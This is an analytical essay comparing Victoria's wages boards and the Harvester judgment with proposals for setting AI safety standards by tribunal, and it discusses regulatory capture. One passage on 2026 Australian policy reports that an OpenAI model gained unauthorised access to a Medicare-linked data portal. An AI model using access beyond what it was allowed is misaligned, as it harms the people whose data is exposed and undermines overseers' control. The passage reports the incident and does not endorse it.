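# Wages boards and the Harvester judgment as precedents for setting AI safety standards by tribunal

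## What does it mean to set a standard by tribunal instead of by statute?

Around 1900, Australian parliaments gave outside bodies the job of setting minimum wages. Victoria, then a self-governing British colony, started in 1896 with wages boards, small panels of employers and employees that each set the lowest lawful pay in one trade. The colonies federated in 1901, and in 1904 the new national parliament created the Commonwealth Court of Conciliation and Arbitration (the Arbitration Court) to settle industrial disputes that crossed state borders. In 1907 its president, Henry Bournes Higgins, had to rule on whether a maker of harvesting machines paid "fair and reasonable" wages. Parliament had not defined the phrase, so Higgins interpreted it as seven shillings a day for an unskilled man. This Harvester judgment shaped Australian pay for decades.

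Legislators who want to regulate artificial intelligence have a similar drafting problem. They want the companies that build the most powerful models to build them safely, but they struggle to write down what "safely" requires, and whatever they write may go out of date quickly. One possible answer is to give a permanent body the power to hear evidence, set requirements and revise them. Australians have already faced, in setting wages, the questions of whether such a body keeps up better than a statute and whether the companies it regulates end up running it.

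The wages boards began as a remedy for sweating, the Victorian term for work at very low pay and long hours, often in bad conditions. Sweating flourished in trades such as clothing, where workers were plentiful and badly organised and many were women. Sweated workers could not bargain for more because somebody hungrier would take the job. Employers who wanted to pay more could be undercut by rivals who paid less. A minimum wage that binds the whole trade prevents rivals from undercutting them by paying less than that minimum.

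Wages in this period were in pounds, shillings and pence. Twelve pence (12d) made a shilling and twenty shillings (20s) made a pound, so Higgins's seven shillings a day came to 42s, or £2 2s, for a six-day week.

### Three ways to make a binding standard

A legislature can write the standard into a statute, as the United States Congress did for wages in 1938, when it put a national minimum of 25 cents an hour into the Fair Labor Standards Act. Any employer or worker could look up the number. The drawback is that only Congress can change it. The federal rate of $7.25 an hour, which took effect in July 2009, was still in force sixteen years later, regardless of changes in rents and grocery prices.

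Parliament can instead state a duty in general words and leave a tribunal to fill in the details. In 1912, South Australia's parliament barred the state's industrial court from ordering less than a living wage, which it defined as enough for "the normal and reasonable needs of the average employee" in the locality. The Act gave no figure. The court set one of 9s a day in 1916 and raised it to 10s 6d in 1918, and neither sum required a vote in parliament. The drawback is that an employer who read only the Act would not have known what to pay. It also fell to a judge, rather than an elected politician, to decide which needs were reasonable.

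Ordinary courts also fill in vague words. A judge in a negligence case decides what "reasonable care" meant, but only for one injured person at a time and after the injury. A wage tribunal made the rule that employers would have to follow from then on, which is much closer to legislating than to judging.

The remaining option is to let the industry write the standard. For wages, an employers' association might publish a scale that its members agree to pay. Members are bound by their membership contract, or because government makes membership compulsory and supervises the association. American stockbrokers work under such an arrangement. A proposal on Lawfare, a US website on law and security, would extend it to AI through a self-regulatory organisation whose board would write and enforce rules against catastrophic risk. According to the proposal, who sits on that board "may be the most consequential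 design choice". People inside an industry know it best, but they also have the most to lose from a strict rule.

Real institutions mix these methods. New York City and New York State both first enacted a $15 minimum wage on the recommendation of a wage board of workers, employers and the public, according to the Center for Labor and a Just Economy, a research centre at Harvard Law School. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, describes similar American boards, usually with equal numbers of worker, employer and government members, which investigate an industry, hold hearings and then make recommendations. Victoria's boards are the more interesting precedent because they made the final decision themselves, at least until a court or a minister intervened.

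A *tribunal* here means a standing body outside parliament that hears interested parties and makes binding decisions, which includes both the wages boards and the Arbitration Court. A *wages board* (Victorian law called it a Special Board) had equal numbers of employers and employees, usually with a neutral chair, and its schedule of minimum rates was a *determination*. The Arbitration Court's binding decisions on pay and conditions were *awards*, a term Australians still use. A *frontier developer* is a company, such as OpenAI, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. For AI, a *standing body* is a permanent institution, public or private, with power to write and revise safety requirements for those companies.

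*Adaptability* means how quickly and how well a standard changes when the facts it rests on change. A tribunal that raised wages every quarter by following a bad price index would act quickly but set the wrong wages. A court that can revise a figure at any time may still leave it unchanged for years.

### Capture

*Capture* occurs when an organised interest steers a regulator to its own advantage. The idea goes back to the Chicago economist George Stigler, although he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his 1971 article on the subject, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

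Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that the state's power to coerce people, which companies lack, is very valuable to an industry because it can bring subsidies, keep out new competitors, weaken substitute products or keep prices up. He thought industries would often prefer control over entry to cash, because new companies would enter to share the cash. His example was the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938. He concluded that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit".

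A democracy can put up with a bad rule because each consumer loses a little from it and doesn't have much reason to study it, while a few producers gain a great deal and have the means to organise. ProMarket (2021), the magazine of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, traces this reasoning to the economist Mancur Olson, who had argued that small groups find it easier to act together.

Stigler's most useful evidence here concerns a rule that looks like protection of the public. By the early 1930s every American state limited the weight of trucks, ostensibly to spare the roads. Railways were then losing short-haul freight to trucks. Texas and Louisiana capped the payload at 7,000 pounds for a truck that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds for a truck that served only one. Across the states, Stigler found looser limits where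 farmers owned many trucks and where average rail hauls were long, which made trucks less of a threat to the railways.

He also found looser limits where the roads were better, as we would expect if legislatures cared about road damage. His text calls all three factors significant, but his figures show this relationship clearly only for four-wheel trucks. The estimate for six-wheel trucks is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Together, the three factors account for about half of the variation between states in the four-wheel limits and a quarter in the six-wheel limits. So organised interests influenced the rules, but much of the variation had other causes, and some of it may have come from concern for the roads.

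Later writers have mostly kept Stigler's insight but dropped his claim that it holds "as a rule". A fiftieth-anniversary assessment on ProMarket lists five core weaknesses in his article, the first being that Stigler "overclaims". The Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) sets out a milder version from Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, in which a rule can improve health or safety and still favour big firms. Proving that a new drug is safe and effective costs so much that large companies cope far better than small innovators, and the US banking reforms of 2010 drove out many smaller banks. This milder version is the relevant one for AI, because a frontier developer could profit from a safety requirement without weakening it if the requirement were expensive enough to keep rivals out.

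Wage tribunals deliberately gave seats to organised employers and employees. Either side might capture the board, or the two might agree at the expense of people who had no seat, such as customers or workers whom the new rate priced out of a job.

### Two meanings of "AI labour-safety standards"

"AI labour-safety standards" can mean two different things. One is protection for workers from AI that employers use to draw up rosters, watch warehouse staff, screen job applicants or replace people outright. The other is safety duties on the companies that build frontier models, such as testing, security and incident reporting. In the second case, the people at risk may be anyone, not mainly the developer's employees.

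Australian politics in 2026 has clear examples of both. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised mandatory AI standards on 15 July. In *Five work-related commitments the PM should include in his mandatory AI standards*, the Centre for Future Work then asked for new rights over AI in the Fair Work Act, the main national employment statute. Industries could add to those rights through collective bargaining, and the Fair Work Commission, Australia's current industrial tribunal, would handle disputes.

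Albanese's 10 November announcement concerned developers. According to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), frontier companies operating in Australia will have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, and report incidents to the government quickly. A new regulator will be able to impose significant penalties. The same day, the government released a review it had commissioned after OpenAI reported that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to a data portal linked to Medicare, the public health insurance system.

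The main question here is the safety duties of frontier developers, and workplace AI is discussed only where it helps explain them. People easily confuse the two. The ACTU's *Unions strongly welcome PM's AI safety regulator and regulation*, a statement from Australia's national union federation, cites the Medicare breach and, a paragraph later, 850 job cuts at the airline Qantas. Both are reasonable concerns for a union, but they probably need different institutions, because an expert who can judge whether a roster is fair may not know whether a model's security controls would stop a thief.

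Australia invented the Harvester method, but for now it seems to be choosing a statute for AI rather than a wages board. Under Albanese's plan, legislation will set the standards and the regulator will enforce them. The Associated Press' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach of a government portal* (2026) likewise describes "legislated AI standards", and Xinhua's report mentions no power for the regulator to rewrite them.

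### Has anyone proposed a wages board for AI?

The closest proposal to setting AI standards by tribunal is Australian and covers AI at work. *For All of Us* (Dyrenfurth, Whitworth and Meagher, 2026), a report from the John Curtin Research Centre with a foreword by the head of the shop workers' union, proposes that the Fair Work Commission take on workplace AI with the help of an expert panel. The panel would advise on binding standards, contribute to reviews of awards and help to resolve disputes over algorithmic management. Part of the report's argument is that the arbitration system coped with mechanisation and then digitisation by taking new kinds of work into its remit, so it can do the same with AI.

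Yet the same authors, who admire the arbitration tradition, would not have the tribunal regulate AI developers. They write that the Fair Work Commission "cannot, and should not" be the sole authority over AI across the economy. For developers, they recommend an Artificial Intelligence Accountability Act, with statutory definitions of "developer" and "catastrophic risk", and annual reviews of developers' risk management by the Australian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute.

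The Center for Labor and Just Economy's *State Sectoral Bargaining Act* (2026), a model law for US states, is closer to the old tribunals. It would create a seven-member labour standards board to supervise bargaining between unions and employers across a whole sector. The two sides would have to reach terms on job losses and job changes due to AI, on AI surveillance, and on the use of AI in hiring, discipline and dismissal. If six months of bargaining and three more of mediation or arbitration failed, either side could ask the board to set the terms. The board would normally need a majority of voting workers to agree first, but it could skip the vote if one side had bargained in serious and sustained bad faith.

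Under the draft, bargainers would have free access to independent technologists who could check claims about AI, since one side will usually know much more than the other about what a system does. Each agreement would run for three to five years, which is normal for a pay scale but a very long time for a rule about AI.

The You On AI Field Guide's *Trade Boards*, an unsigned and undated online entry, makes the most explicit use of the analogy but is the weakest source. It describes the boards that Britain created in 1909 for four sweated trades, including chain-making and ready-made tailoring, and calls them "a suggestive model" for a standing body of technology companies, affected workers and members of the public that would set binding conditions on the deployment of AI. The entry notes that such a board would need inspectors who could audit algorithms and impose penalties. But its subject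 is again employers and workplaces, and it does not explain how the members would settle a technical disagreement.

A limited search found no published proposal to set frontier safety standards through a wages board or a Harvester-style tribunal, though one may exist. For now, the comparison is an argument from analogy and deserves the suspicion due to any such argument. The two cases are alike in one respect. A developer that spends an extra three months on testing may lose ground to one that does not, much as employers who paid decent wages lost orders to those who ran sweatshops, and a rule that binds everyone helps in both cases. They are less alike in who would sit on the board. A bootmaker on a wages board knew what bootmakers earned, and the board's decision would soon affect the bootmaker's own pay. It is much less obvious who should sit opposite a frontier developer.

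## How did Victoria's wages boards fix minimum wages?

Victoria's economy collapsed in the early 1890s. A property bubble burst in Melbourne, British investors stopped sending money, and in 1893 more than half of Australia's surviving trading banks suspended business. *The Political Economy of Minimum Wage Setting* (Seltzer 2024) reports that Victoria's output, measured in the prices of the day, fell by 34 per cent between 1890 and 1894. One trade unionist in three was out of work in 1893. Maritime workers, shearers and coal miners had gone on strike in 1890 and 1891 and lost badly, and the unions began turning to parliament for gains they could no longer win from employers.

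The push for wages boards, though, came largely from middle-class reformers. *The Age*, a Melbourne newspaper, had been reporting since the early 1880s on people who sewed at home for very little pay, and factory inspectors confirmed the stories. The reformers formed an Anti-Sweating League in 1895. Hammond, an American economist, went to Victoria in 1911 to watch the boards and interviewed many of the people involved. His *The Minimum Wage in Great Britain and Australia* reports that the League's leaders had at first suspected the newspapers and inspectors of exaggerating. It also reports that the League and the chief factory inspector first wanted to license home workers, so that inspectors could check whether their homes were sanitary. Members of parliament objected in the name of "the sanctity of the home", and in any case a licence would not have raised anyone's pay.

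Alexander Peacock, the minister in charge of factories, drew the idea for wages boards from his own experience. *Australian Wage Policy* (Hancock 2013) reproduces the story as Peacock told it to Hammond. As a youth, Peacock was a clerk at a gold mine near Ballarat whose owner, a former miner, announced a pay cut of 3s a week. The men asked for a meeting, with Peacock as secretary. The owner argued that profits had fallen and the men should share the loss. They described how they lived and asked him, as an old comrade, to think what losing 3s would do to them. He gave way. Peacock thought the law could make employers in the sweated trades have the same kind of discussion with their workers.

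Peacock may not deserve all the credit. Hancock also cites an account in which Alfred Deakin, then a Victorian minister, discussed a scheme for trade boards in London in 1887 and drafted a bill when he got home. The mine was also not much like a sweated trade. Its owner knew his men and had done their job, while a woman finishing coats in her kitchen might never meet the manufacturer who sold them. In such trades, the law would have to bring employers and workers together to negotiate, and then bind employers who had not taken part.

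Peacock's bill covered women and young people, and men only if they were Chinese. Members of parliament extended it to all men, over Peacock's protests. Higgins was one of those members, eleven years before the Harvester case. According to Hammond, the argument for the change was that clothing factories paid by the piece, so a board could hardly fix the price of a piece for women without fixing it for men.

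### From request to inspection

The bill became law in July 1896. Only New Zealand had passed a minimum wage law earlier, in 1894. Victoria began with six trades: boots, bread, clothing, shirts, underclothing and furniture.

A board usually began with a request from the trade, nearly always from the workers, though Victoria's *Factories and Shops Act 1896* let the government appoint one whenever it saw fit. Each board had between four and ten members, half for the employers and half for the workers. By Hammond's time, employers' associations and unions normally nominated the members and the government appointed them. If a fifth of the employers or workers in the trade objected, that side held an election instead. The workers' members were almost always union officials (Seltzer and Borland 2016, *The Impact of the 1896 Factory and Shops Act on Victorian Labour*). Unions therefore gained guaranteed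 representation on the boards, and their membership grew quickly after 1900.

The members then had fourteen days to agree on an outsider as chair. If they couldn't, the government chose one. Between 1902 and 1905 the employers picked the chair, which gave them an effective veto. Police magistrates often chaired the boards, and the same men were used repeatedly unless somebody thought they had shown bias. A bare majority could pass a rate, so the chair decided tied votes.

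Boards met about once a week, sometimes for many weeks. They heard evidence about the cost of living, demand for the trade's goods, the costs of doing business and competition from imports. A young official from the chief factory inspector's office took the minutes and helped the chair keep the board within the law. Otherwise the meetings were informal and often bad-tempered. Hammond saw members insult each other, but he also heard employers admit that a rise was due. He heard workers accept less than they wanted because they had come to believe the trade could not afford more. He thought a sensible chair's compromise usually fitted economic conditions better than either side's claim.

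The resulting determination set separate rates by occupation, sex, and age or experience. It also limited the number of apprentices and "improvers" (juniors learning a trade without an apprentice's contract), because employers could otherwise avoid the adult minimum by hiring cheaper juniors. Later boards also set standard hours and the rates for overtime and Sundays. The Act allowed only piece rates for work done at home, presumably because nobody could check an outworker's hours.

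The chair signed the determination and the government published it in the *Government Gazette*, the official notice sheet. Parliament did not vote on it. The rates took effect on a date the board chose, at least fourteen days after its decision, and stayed in force until a board met to replace them. Most rates did not change from one year to the next.

Employers had to post the rates near the factory door, where workers could easily read them, and keep records of what they paid each person. An underpaid worker typically complained to the union secretary, who took the matter to the chief factory inspector. The fine for a first offence was at most £10. A third offence carried a fine of £50 to £100, and the factory automatically lost its registration. Prosecutions rose from 14 in 1897 to 166 in 1913, roughly in line with the growth of the system, and about seven in ten ended in conviction. Inspectors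 reported that most trades obeyed, but their own department was responsible for enforcement. They relied heavily on complaints from workers, who could detect underpayment by comparing their pay with the posted rates.

### Rates without a formula

The Act's only wage figure was a minimum of 2s 6d a week for anyone working in a factory, about a seventeenth of the wage Higgins would later call fair and reasonable for a labourer. Seltzer describes it as in effect a ban on unpaid apprenticeships, and could identify only 23 workers in the official returns who earned exactly that amount. In setting wages above this minimum, the Act required boards to consider the "nature kind and class of the work", how the workers did it, and anything else the government might prescribe. A board could not work out from these criteria whether a boot clicker should get 30s or 50s.

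Parliament set limits on working hours itself. The same Act limited women and children under sixteen to 48 hours a week and, with exceptions for busy periods, ten hours a day, finishing by nine in the evening. One limit on hours could apply to every factory in the colony, but one adult wage would have been too low to matter in some trades and too high for employers in others to pay.

A 1903 amendment required boards to follow the average rates that "reputable employers" paid to workers of average capacity, but parliament defined neither group. eMelbourne's *Wages Boards* explains that where the whole trade paid badly, the reputable employers did too, and that employers objected when boards took "reputable" to mean "best". Parliament dropped the requirement in 1907.

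So the boards worked out their own principles, partly by looking at each other's decisions. In 1901 the Furniture Board was considering a minimum of 32s a week for women who wove wire. The employers objected that this was out of line with what other boards had set for women, not that it would ruin them or cost jobs. The board adopted it anyway, and within a year several of the trades under those other boards had raised their women's rates to about 32s. A common standard for these women's pay was starting to form, though no statute had created one.

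The boards' other guide was the market wage. Seltzer, using more than 19,000 minimum rates from 1900 to 1913, finds that some boards roughly copied what their trade already paid, while others set higher rates. Seltzer and Borland find that the lowest adult minimum in each trade came to 80 per cent of the trade's average wage for men and 87 per cent for women. Modern national minimums are much lower relative to average pay, ranging in 2013 from 27 per cent in the United States to 69 per cent in Turkey. This comparison slightly exaggerates the difference, because a minimum for a single trade will sit closer to that trade's average than a national minimum does to the national average.

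When a board raised its minimum, average pay in the trade rose too, most clearly in trades where the average had been close to the minimum. This is stronger evidence that the determinations did more than record existing wages. Yet Seltzer and Borland found little effect on employment. Their simplest estimates show a small loss of jobs, but it disappears under other methods. They suspect the effect was small partly because board members were insiders who knew what their trade could afford. If so, the boards were useful because they drew on the knowledge of the people with the most to gain or lose from the rate.

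### The Boot Board changes its mind

The Boot Board was one of the first to face the problem. Early in 1897 it set a minimum of 7s 6d a day for adult men. Employers complained almost at once, and within months the board cut the rate by a fifth, to 6s. This lowered a bootmaker's minimum for a six-day week from 45s to 36s.

The chair, Mr Keogh, gave his reasons that November. The evidence had convinced him that the higher rate would force "a large number of men out of the factories". He said manufacturers would bring in more machinery, and Victoria's boot trade with the other colonies "would be crippled if not lost altogether", which would cost still more jobs.

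These were respectable reasons. The colonies had not yet federated, and a Melbourne manufacturer who sold boots in Sydney competed with firms that no Victorian board could regulate. A board should also be able to correct a rate quickly if it learns the rate is too high, and this one cut its rate much faster than most parliaments could have. But Keogh was forecasting, on evidence that came at least partly from employers who would save 1s 6d a day on every man at the minimum. The board never found out whether the factories would have emptied. An AI company that opposed a costly safety requirement could make the same argument about developers in other countries, and a tribunal would find it just as hard to check.

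Later events suggest that the employers had not simply taken over the board. Mary Rankin, a British scholar who spent several months in Victoria, concluded that even the reduced minimum raised bootmakers' pay in 1898, partly by shutting less competent workers out of the trade. The minimum also rose above 6s a day. A speaker in Hansard's *House of Representatives* (1902) cited evidence that the president of the boot workers' union had given to a royal commission the year before. By then the Melbourne minimum was £2 2s a week, or 7s a day, for all but 30 or 40 men. Higgins arrived at the same figure in 1907 by a very different method.

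After federation, concern about competitors also led the arbitration court in New South Wales to refuse to set boot wages above the Victorian board's rate. The Australian Bureau of Statistics gives this as an example of how closely the states' economies affected one another.

### From six boards to 125

In 1900 the government asked parliament to allow boards in any factory trade. The Victorian Chamber of Manufactures objected that nobody had shown sweating in most of these trades. The government replied that employers in several trades, some of them large, had applied for boards themselves because they hoped to stop competitors from undercutting them. Parliament agreed, so boards could now be set up in trades where no sweating had been shown.

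The government set up 28 new boards in 1901 and 1902. Growth slowed after William Irvine, who thought the boards were "practically strangling industries", became premier in 1902. It picked up under his successor, and an amendment in 1907 opened the system to almost every trade. Elford (2002), in *Wages Boards*, counts 49 boards in 1907 and more than 90 by 1910.

On Seltzer's figures, Victoria had 125 boards by 1913, covering over 150,000 workers, or about 26 per cent of its workforce. His earlier paper with Borland gave a figure of 113,807 workers. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Operations Under Arbitration and Wages Board Acts*, an official return from the period, lists 131 boards at the end of 1913, of which 123 had made a determination, and estimates that the boards covered 150,000 people in 1915. The number of boards is fairly certain, but the number of workers could be wrong by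 a quarter or more.

Some boards, such as those for cigars and saddlery, used a single adult rate for a time. The gold-mining board, by contrast, set 216 minimum rates for 4,464 workers, or about one for every 21. Of these, 168 were for quartz mining, which had separate rates for 28 occupations in each of six districts, and the other 48 were for other kinds of mining and for juniors.

A parliament would be unlikely to debate the pay of each grade of miner in each district. Wages boards' determinations became that detailed because people had reasons to ask for particular rates. In 1902, for example, Fosters Brewery complained that its trade's determination forced it to overpay three men who cleaned bottles, and later determinations included a rate for bottle cleaners. A board could fix a problem that small, but each added rate was another it had to keep up to date.

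Hammond thought the system had worked. Sweating had practically gone from Melbourne, strikes were rare in trades with boards, and he could find only one manufacturer, a brush maker, who had left the state to escape them. Factory employment had doubled between 1896 and 1910, from 40,814 to 83,053. That growth is weaker evidence than it seems, since 1896 was close to the bottom of a depression and employment would probably have recovered anyway. His conversations with employers are better evidence. In 1912 the leaders of the Chamber of Manufactures, which had fought the boards in 1900, told him that their members no longer wanted to abolish the boards, partly because they feared the federal Arbitration Court more.

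Every other state except Western Australia adopted wages boards at some point. Victoria's lasted until 1982, when Conciliation and Arbitration Boards replaced them.

### The British and American copies

The British government sent an investigator, Ernest Aves, to Australia and New Zealand in 1907. He came back sympathetic but cautious, and warned against assuming that what worked in the colonies would work in Britain. The Spectator (1908) welcomed the warning and compared that assumption to thinking that a small town's system of government would suit the whole country. Winston Churchill, then the minister for trade, introduced a bill anyway, and it became the Trade Boards Act 1909.

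Churchill's boards differed from Victoria's in two ways that matter for anyone designing a similar body. They included a few members representing the public as well as equal numbers of employers and workers, and their rates became binding only after his department, the Board of Trade, approved them. In chain-making, where women hammered links by hand in small workshops, the board raised average pay by about 60 per cent, according to figures Hammond collected. Some employers recovered part of the money by charging the women up to 50 per cent more for the use of tools. The lace board was more cautious because its trade faced foreign competition, and the first tailoring rates disappointed the workers.

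Parliament extended the boards to many more trades and renamed them wages councils in 1945. Research that Seltzer and Borland cite found that between 1978 and 1993 the councils narrowed pay differences within industries without creating unemployment. The government still abolished them in 1993. Low-paid workers in most trades then had no legal minimum wage until 1999, when Britain introduced a single national one.

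Americans took up the idea at about the same time. Hammond told them in 1913 that compulsory arbitration would probably require changes to the federal and state constitutions, and recommended that they study Victoria's simpler boards. Massachusetts had already passed a law in 1912 under which boards of employers, workers and members of the public recommended minimum rates for women and children. The state could not fine employers who ignored the rates, but it could publish their names. More than a dozen states passed minimum wage laws over the next decade, several with boards and real penalties. In 1923 the US Supreme Court struck down the minimum wage law for women in Washington, DC, as a violation of freedom of contract, and most of the state laws became unenforceable. The Court reversed itself in 1937, which allowed state boards to start again. New York was still using one when it moved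 to $15 an hour.

The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 combined a statutory minimum wage with a small amount of tribunal discretion. The national minimum began at 25 cents an hour and rose to 30 cents after a year. Committees representing employers, workers and the public could recommend a higher minimum for their industry, up to 40 cents. Once the national minimum reached 30 cents, they had a range of only ten cents, whereas Victoria's boards had almost no statutory minimum and no maximum. The committees' discretion was also temporary, because the Act would raise the minimum to 40 cents in every industry after seven years. Congress abolished the committees in 1949, except in Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands.

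## How did the Harvester judgment turn "fair and reasonable" into a sum of money?

The Harvester case started as an argument over tax. In 1906 Australian makers of farm machinery faced growing competition from North America and wanted the federal parliament to tax imports. Alfred Deakin, the prime minister, was willing, but members of parliament asked what factory workers would gain. Deakin answered with a policy called New Protection, under which parliament would shelter manufacturers from foreign competitors so that they could afford decent wages, and would then make sure they paid those wages. *Responsible government in the Dominions*, an early treatise on the constitutions of Britain's self-governing colonies, describes the policy as a counterpart to the high tariff, intended to give workers their share of the manufacturers' gains.

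Two Acts set out the bargain. The Customs Tariff Act 1906 put a duty of £12 on each imported stripper-harvester, a machine that gathered and threshed grain in one pass and sold for about £70. The Excise Tariff Act 1906 put an excise of £6 on each one built in Australia, but exempted makers who paid "fair and reasonable" wages. The exemption therefore raised a local maker's advantage over importers from £6 to £12 per machine. Parliament also set maximum prices for local harvesters, and the government could halve the import duty if makers charged more.

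Deakin at first planned to use existing wage standards. As Hancock recounts, he told parliament that the wages boards would settle what was reasonable in Victoria, and that the going rate in the district would apply elsewhere. Within about two weeks he dropped the plan to exempt employers who followed the Victorian boards, because the Attorney-General thought that tying a federal tax to state tribunals would breach the constitution's ban on taxes that discriminate between states. The Act kept the words "fair and reasonable" but did not use the boards to define them.

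Instead, the Act exempted goods if the makers' pay and conditions met any one of four tests:

- both houses of parliament had declared them fair and reasonable by resolution;
- they followed an award under the Conciliation and Arbitration Act 1904;
- they followed an industrial agreement filed under that Act;
- the president of the Arbitration Court, or a state judge or state industrial authority to whom he referred the matter, had declared them fair and reasonable.

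Deakin expected parliament to use the first route rarely. The machinery makers had neither an award nor a filed agreement, so in practice they had to apply to the president.

They had good reason to apply. The excise on one harvester was £6, or 120s. Raising a labourer's wage from 36s to 42s a week cost 6s a week, so the excise on one harvester would cover the rise for twenty weeks. A maker who needed less than twenty weeks of such a labourer's time to build each machine would save money by paying the higher wage. Hugh Victor McKay, whose factory outside Melbourne employed 495 people, could have given all of them an extra 6s a week for £148 10s a week, about the excise on 25 harvesters.

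### O'Connor's agreement

The first president of the Arbitration Court, Richard O'Connor, handled the early applications much as the chair of a wages board might have. In June 1907, for an application from the Adelaide firm Bagshaw, he brought together representatives of employers and workers, who agreed on a scale of wages. An unskilled man would get 39s for a 48-hour week, or 6s 6d a day. Blacksmiths, fitters, woodworkers and other tradesmen would get 15s a week more, and semi-skilled men between 6s and 9s more.

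O'Connor then treated the agreed scale as the test of what was fair and reasonable, and exempted 108 manufacturers who paid at least that much. He did not have to decide what a labourer needed, and manufacturers knew in advance which wages would qualify. But the method depended on the two sides agreeing, and the deal could be no better for the workers than their bargaining position allowed.

Higgins took over as president later in 1907. Hancock finds no sign in the hearing or the decision that Higgins treated the Bagshaw settlement as a precedent.

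### The test case

About 112 applications from Victorian manufacturers were waiting. Higgins wrote in his judgment, *Ex parte H. V. McKay* (1907), that he chose McKay's because the factory was among the largest and had the widest variety of workers, and because the application would be "keenly fought". The other applicants could not reargue the same points, though each could show that its business was exceptional. The hearing ran from 7 October to 1 November, and Higgins gave his decision a week later.

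Few of McKay's workers belonged to a union, but Higgins let unions appear against him. These unions represented skilled and semi-skilled men, but no labourers. Their barrister, Frank Gavan Duffy, wanted to argue that McKay was making large profits behind the tariff and should share them. Higgins would not order McKay to open his books. McKay's barrister, William Schutt, had conceded that his client could afford whatever wage Higgins thought fair, and Higgins held that profits were irrelevant anyway. He treated wages like the cost of raw materials, which a manufacturer has to pay whether or not the business makes money.

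Schutt had prepared evidence about the work and the going rates of pay, and was surprised that Higgins wanted to hear about the cost of living. He asked to wait until the unions had raised the subject and then reply. Higgins told him that McKay had to show that his wages were fair, which nobody could do without considering the cost of living, and refused an adjournment. When Higgins later gave him a last chance to call evidence on living costs, Schutt said that he could only have called some of McKay's own workmen, which he did not want to do, and that he could not contradict the unions' evidence on rents.

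The burden of proof mattered because the evidence was so thin. It fell on McKay, so the gaps counted against him rather than against the unions, which would otherwise have had to prove that 36s was too little.

The company's main witness was McKay's brother George, who set every wage in the factory. He said he had tried "to get labour at the cheapest price that I honestly could". Until the application, the wages book listed a rate for each man but no job classifications. The company was in effect asking Higgins to approve whatever George had decided to pay.

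### From household budgets to seven shillings

Higgins reasoned that parliament would have had no need to legislate unless it wanted workers to get something they could not get by bargaining alone with an employer. So the wages employers already paid could not be the test. The only other standard he could think of was "the normal needs of the average employee", regarded as a person living in a civilised community. If a man lends out his horses on condition of fair and reasonable treatment, Higgins said, the borrower must give them food, water, shelter and rest. A worker's wage had to buy the human equivalent, which he called "frugal comfort".

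Justice Heydon of the New South Wales arbitration court had already said in 1905 that every worker should earn enough to marry and bring up a family in some small comfort, though he put no figure on it. Higgins could have read the Act differently and asked whether McKay paid the generally prevailing rate, which was close to what Deakin had told parliament. He chose the reading that did more for workers, and then had to find out what frugal comfort cost.

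Eleven households supplied evidence of their spending. Three wives testified, and eight men brought figures, most of which their wives had drawn up or helped with. Two lists left out rent, three left out clothing, and one left out tea and flour. More seriously, none of the men was a labourer. They were mostly tradesmen or union officials, and of the five whose pay came out in evidence, most earned £2 14s a week and one earned £3.

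Higgins worked from the items the lists had in common, such as groceries, meat, milk, bread and fuel, and added 7s for rent, which an estate agent had said was about the most a labourer would pay. This came to £1 12s 5d a week for a home of about five people. McKay usually paid labourers 6s a day, or 36s for a six-day week, which left 3s 7d for clothes, boots, furniture, lighting, fares, insurance, union dues, tobacco, illness and everything else. Higgins concluded that 36s was not enough.

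The sum mixed two standards of living by combining the cost of the food a tradesman's family bought with the rent a labourer could afford. The estate agent called a house at 7s "a very inferior place", and other witnesses described labourers' houses as unfit to live in. Higgins used the rent figure without asking whether such a house was compatible with frugal comfort.

Hancock filled the gaps in the lists and arrived at a full budget of about £2 13s 6d a week. Adjusting this only for the labourer's cheaper rent, as Higgins did with the items he counted, gives about £2 10s 6d, or 8s 5d a day. But that figure wouldn't measure need either, since these families spent £2 10s or more because they earned it. Schutt made the same objection at the hearing, noting that nobody on 36s had given evidence. Higgins replied that if families on £2 10s could barely manage, those on less must be worse off.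 He was also struck by Mrs Russell's evidence that when her husband earned 36s in a candle factory, she could not give him meat on about three days a week. His judgment does not mention that the Russells had six children.

McKay laid men off between seasons and didn't pay them for public holidays or for time lost when machinery broke down, so a labourer on 6s a day would often take home less than 36s a week. Higgins noted the seasonal layoffs but made no allowance for them.

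Higgins then turned from needs to what other employers paid, and the seven shillings came from those wages. Melbourne's Metropolitan Board, the City Council and thirteen of seventeen municipal councils in Victoria paid labourers at least 7s a day. The Woodworkers' Board had set 7s in July. The railway workshops paid only 6s 6d, but he set them aside because he presumed that the railways aimed at a profit. He wrote that he had hesitated mainly between 7s and 7s 6d, and chose 7s because he did not think he could refuse an exemption to an employer who was paying it.

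Higgins's survey was selective. A historian whom Hancock cites found that when Victorian boards set a minimum for unskilled labour before 1907, the usual figure was 36s a week, the same as McKay paid. Higgins gave little weight to boards bound by the "reputable employers" rule, but he did not follow the Furniture Board either, which was free of the rule and had set 8s a day for labourers. He also said that the Adelaide agreement had a minimum of 7s 6d a day, when according to Hancock it was 6s 6d. His figure for carpenters under the South Australian agreements, 10s a day, is a shilling more than 39s plus 15s a week would give, so he may have been working from a different document.

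Hancock concludes that the seven shillings "lacked any real basis in measured or estimated needs". He thinks Higgins wanted to use the Act to improve labourers' lives and picked a rate that nobody could call excessive, since respectable employers already paid it. That seems right. The household budgets were barely enough to justify refusing McKay, who had the burden of proof and had offered nothing in reply. They did not show that 42s was the right wage, and if anything they suggested a higher one.

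Still, the number was workable, partly because it came from existing practice. Thirteen councils had shown that an employer could pay it. A tribunal deciding how much testing of an AI model was "reasonable" might well do the same, and require every frontier developer to test as much as the more careful ones already did. This would raise the standard of the less careful developers, but the tribunal still wouldn't know whether that standard was high enough.

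### Margins for skill

Once Higgins had decided that the labourers' pay was too low, he could have simply refused the exemption. But McKay might then have raised it to 7s, applied again, and discovered that some other wage was also wrong, so Higgins attached a schedule of rates for the whole factory. Each skilled trade got the labourer's 7s plus an extra amount, which Australians came to call a margin. The judgment gives enough of the rates McKay was paying to show what the schedule would have changed.

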